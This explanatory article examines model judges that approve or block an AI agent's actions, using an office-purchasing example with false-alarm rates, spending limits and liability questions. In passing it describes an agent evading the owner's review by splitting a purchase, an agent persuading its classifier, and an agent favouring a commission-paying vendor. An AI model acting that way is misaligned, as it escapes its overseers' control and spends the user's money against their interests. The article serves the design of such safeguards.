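OpenAI has a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. It approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. These figures show that Auto-review is convenient, but not whether its decisions are correct. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figure that Auto-review catches 90.3% of overeager actions.

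A model judges an action much better if it can see what the action will do. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a program that secretly damaged files, and paired each with a safe task that used the same command. A model that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. When the researchers ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and showed the model what had changed, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%, with a typical delay of 3.2 seconds per decision.

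Nobody can try out a payment this way, because it takes effect outside the isolated copy. But an online basket shows the items, the delivery charge and the total before the agent pays. To judge whether the items are needed and reasonably priced, the model also needs information about what is in the cupboard and what other shops charge. Auto mode's classifier would not receive prices that the agent had looked up, because Anthropic removes tool results from its input.

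### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a low rate of wrongly blocked actions can produce many false alarms if almost all actions are harmless. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, b the share of harmless actions that the judge blocks, and m the share of harmful actions that it misses. Then:

```
false alarms per harmful action caught = (1 − h) × b / (h × (1 − m))
```

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. At auto mode's first published rates, the judge blocks 0.4% of the 999 harmless actions, or about 4, and catches the harmful one 83% of the time. That makes 4.8 false alarms for each harmful action caught, or 5.8 interruptions including the catch. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

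| Judge | Harmless actions interrupted | Harmful actions caught | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 4.8 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% | 93.4% | 91 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 19.0% | about 1,040 |
| Person who sees every action | 100% | 13.6% | about 7,350 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table gives only a rough comparison. It still shows why Anthropic added the second stage, which misses more harmful actions but removes about 95% of the false alarms. The result also depends on how rare harm is. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the complete auto mode would raise 48 false alarms for each harmful action it caught.

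At auto mode's rates, an office that places 20 orders a week, or about 1,000 a year, could expect about four false alarms a year. Not all of them need the owner's attention, because auto mode gives the agent the reason for each block and the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Judgment inside fixed limits

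Many designers combine fixed rules, a model and a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order: apply the prohibitions, then the automatic permissions, and send whatever remains to a person. Auto mode puts a model before the person. The office could use these steps, in this order:

```
refuse:  vendor not approved, or amount > 200,
         or week's total would exceed 500
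allow:   item on the stock list, at or below its listed price
judge:   anything else up to $100 (a model decides)
ask:     anything else (the owner decides)
```

A $64 order of paper goes through automatically. The model decides about a $35 kettle, and the owner decides about a $190 espresso machine. Even if the model approved everything, the office could lose no more than $500 a week, and a solver can check that limit. The owner could also give the model its own budget of $100 a week, so that the agent couldn't avoid the owner by splitting a $180 purchase into two $90 orders.

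The fixed rules also mean the model doesn't have to review routine purchases. If too many ordinary actions are going to the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to adjust the fixed boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. In the office, that means adding oat milk to the stock list once the model has approved it several times.

The $100 line is an approval threshold, which finance departments have used for decades. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, divides it into a measure (such as the amount of one purchase), a limit, and an escalation path, which specifies who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. In an example from online advertising, an agent with a $20,000 limit proposes a $25,000 purchase, and a person approves it on condition that the seller reports on delivery every week. US law has used such thresholds since 1994, when officials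 could spend up to $2,500 without getting competing quotes. The limit is now $15,000.

The owner can estimate the price above which asking is worthwhile. Suppose 5% of the purchases that the model approves are a complete waste of money, and the owner would catch half of those if asked. Asking about a purchase of x dollars then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × x on average and costs $2.50 of the owner's time, so it is worthwhile above $100. If the owner clicks through prompts and catches only 13.6% of the bad purchases, as the testers did, the threshold rises to about $368, which is above the $200 cap, so asking would never be worthwhile.

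An action should be judged by whether somebody can undo it as well as by its price. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* uses reversibility as one way to sort actions. The model could reasonably decide whether to buy a $150 lamp that the shop will take back, while the owner decides whether to buy a $60 cake with a name on it. But very detailed categories take more work to maintain.

The owner could also review a week's shopping list at once. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it showed them. Some of the plan rejections were probably requests for changes, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual requests.

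### Three objections to model judges

Critics object that a model may give different answers to the same question. Yan had a model label the possible consequences of 20 tools, ten times each. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones did not. This is a serious problem because model judges handle the difficult cases. People are inconsistent too, as the drop in attention during Anthropic's sessions shows. The owner can reduce the inconsistency by turning decisions into rules. For example, after refusing single-origin coffee once, the owner can set a price limit on coffee so that neither the owner nor the model has to decide again.

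Nobody can prove in advance what a model will approve, so the owner can only test it. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test orders, its error rate on similar orders is probably below 1%, but the gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 81% on ambiguous tasks shows how much the result depends on the kind of task. No solver can predict what a tired owner will approve either. It is more practical to prove that the outer limits hold and use the model only where the owner could tolerate its mistakes.

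The judging model may also share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose the agent proposes an unwise purchase in 2% of orders and the judge misses 17% of those purchases. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.34% of orders go wrong. But if both misread an instruction like "nothing fancy" in the same way, the figure could be close to 2%.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. This makes the judgment more independent, but two copies of one model may still interpret a request the same way. Using a different model as the judge could help, as could giving the judge facts that did not come from the agent, such as a stock count. But better evidence cannot fully make up for a weak judge. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker model the same report of a command's effects, it blocked 4.9% of safe tasks instead of 53.9%, but the share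 of dangerous tasks that ended in harm did not fall.

### Who pays for an unwise purchase

Some purchases will satisfy every rule, pass the judge's review and still waste money. Wagman (2026) gives an example in a November Fortune essay, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* An agent planning a family holiday on a $5,000 budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

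Existing ways to dispute a payment may help in some cases, but Wagman finds no rule that decides who should bear the loss when the agent's judgment was at fault. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, or the payment provider. For now, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids part of the problem by asking the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout.

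One solution Wagman suggests is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. Businesses that had not adopted the technology had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

Suppose the office's agent buys a $190 espresso machine. If the owner asked for coffee, the agent's provider could probably have prevented the mistake most cheaply, with a two-cent check of the order against the request. If the owner asked for "anything useful for the kitchen", the owner could have prevented it more cheaply by giving a clearer instruction. The vendor could not have known what the office needed, but accepting a return may be the cheapest way to limit the loss.

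Approval prompts complicate this test. If the owner clicked "approve" for the espresso machine, the provider can argue that the owner made the decision. A rule that always put the loss on the person who approved would give providers a reason to show more prompts, even though people catch fewer mistakes as prompts accumulate.

Some of the terms Wagman wants in signed mandates like AP2's need no judge. For example, a monitor could enforce "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" if vendors reliably marked which purchases were refundable. Conflicts of interest are harder to detect. If the agent's provider earned a commission from Harbour Office, the agent might buy paper there for $60 when Northside charged $48, and either order would be within the limits. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman notes that business models change and proposes a duty of loyalty like the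 one financial advisers owe their clients. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will settle liability themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.
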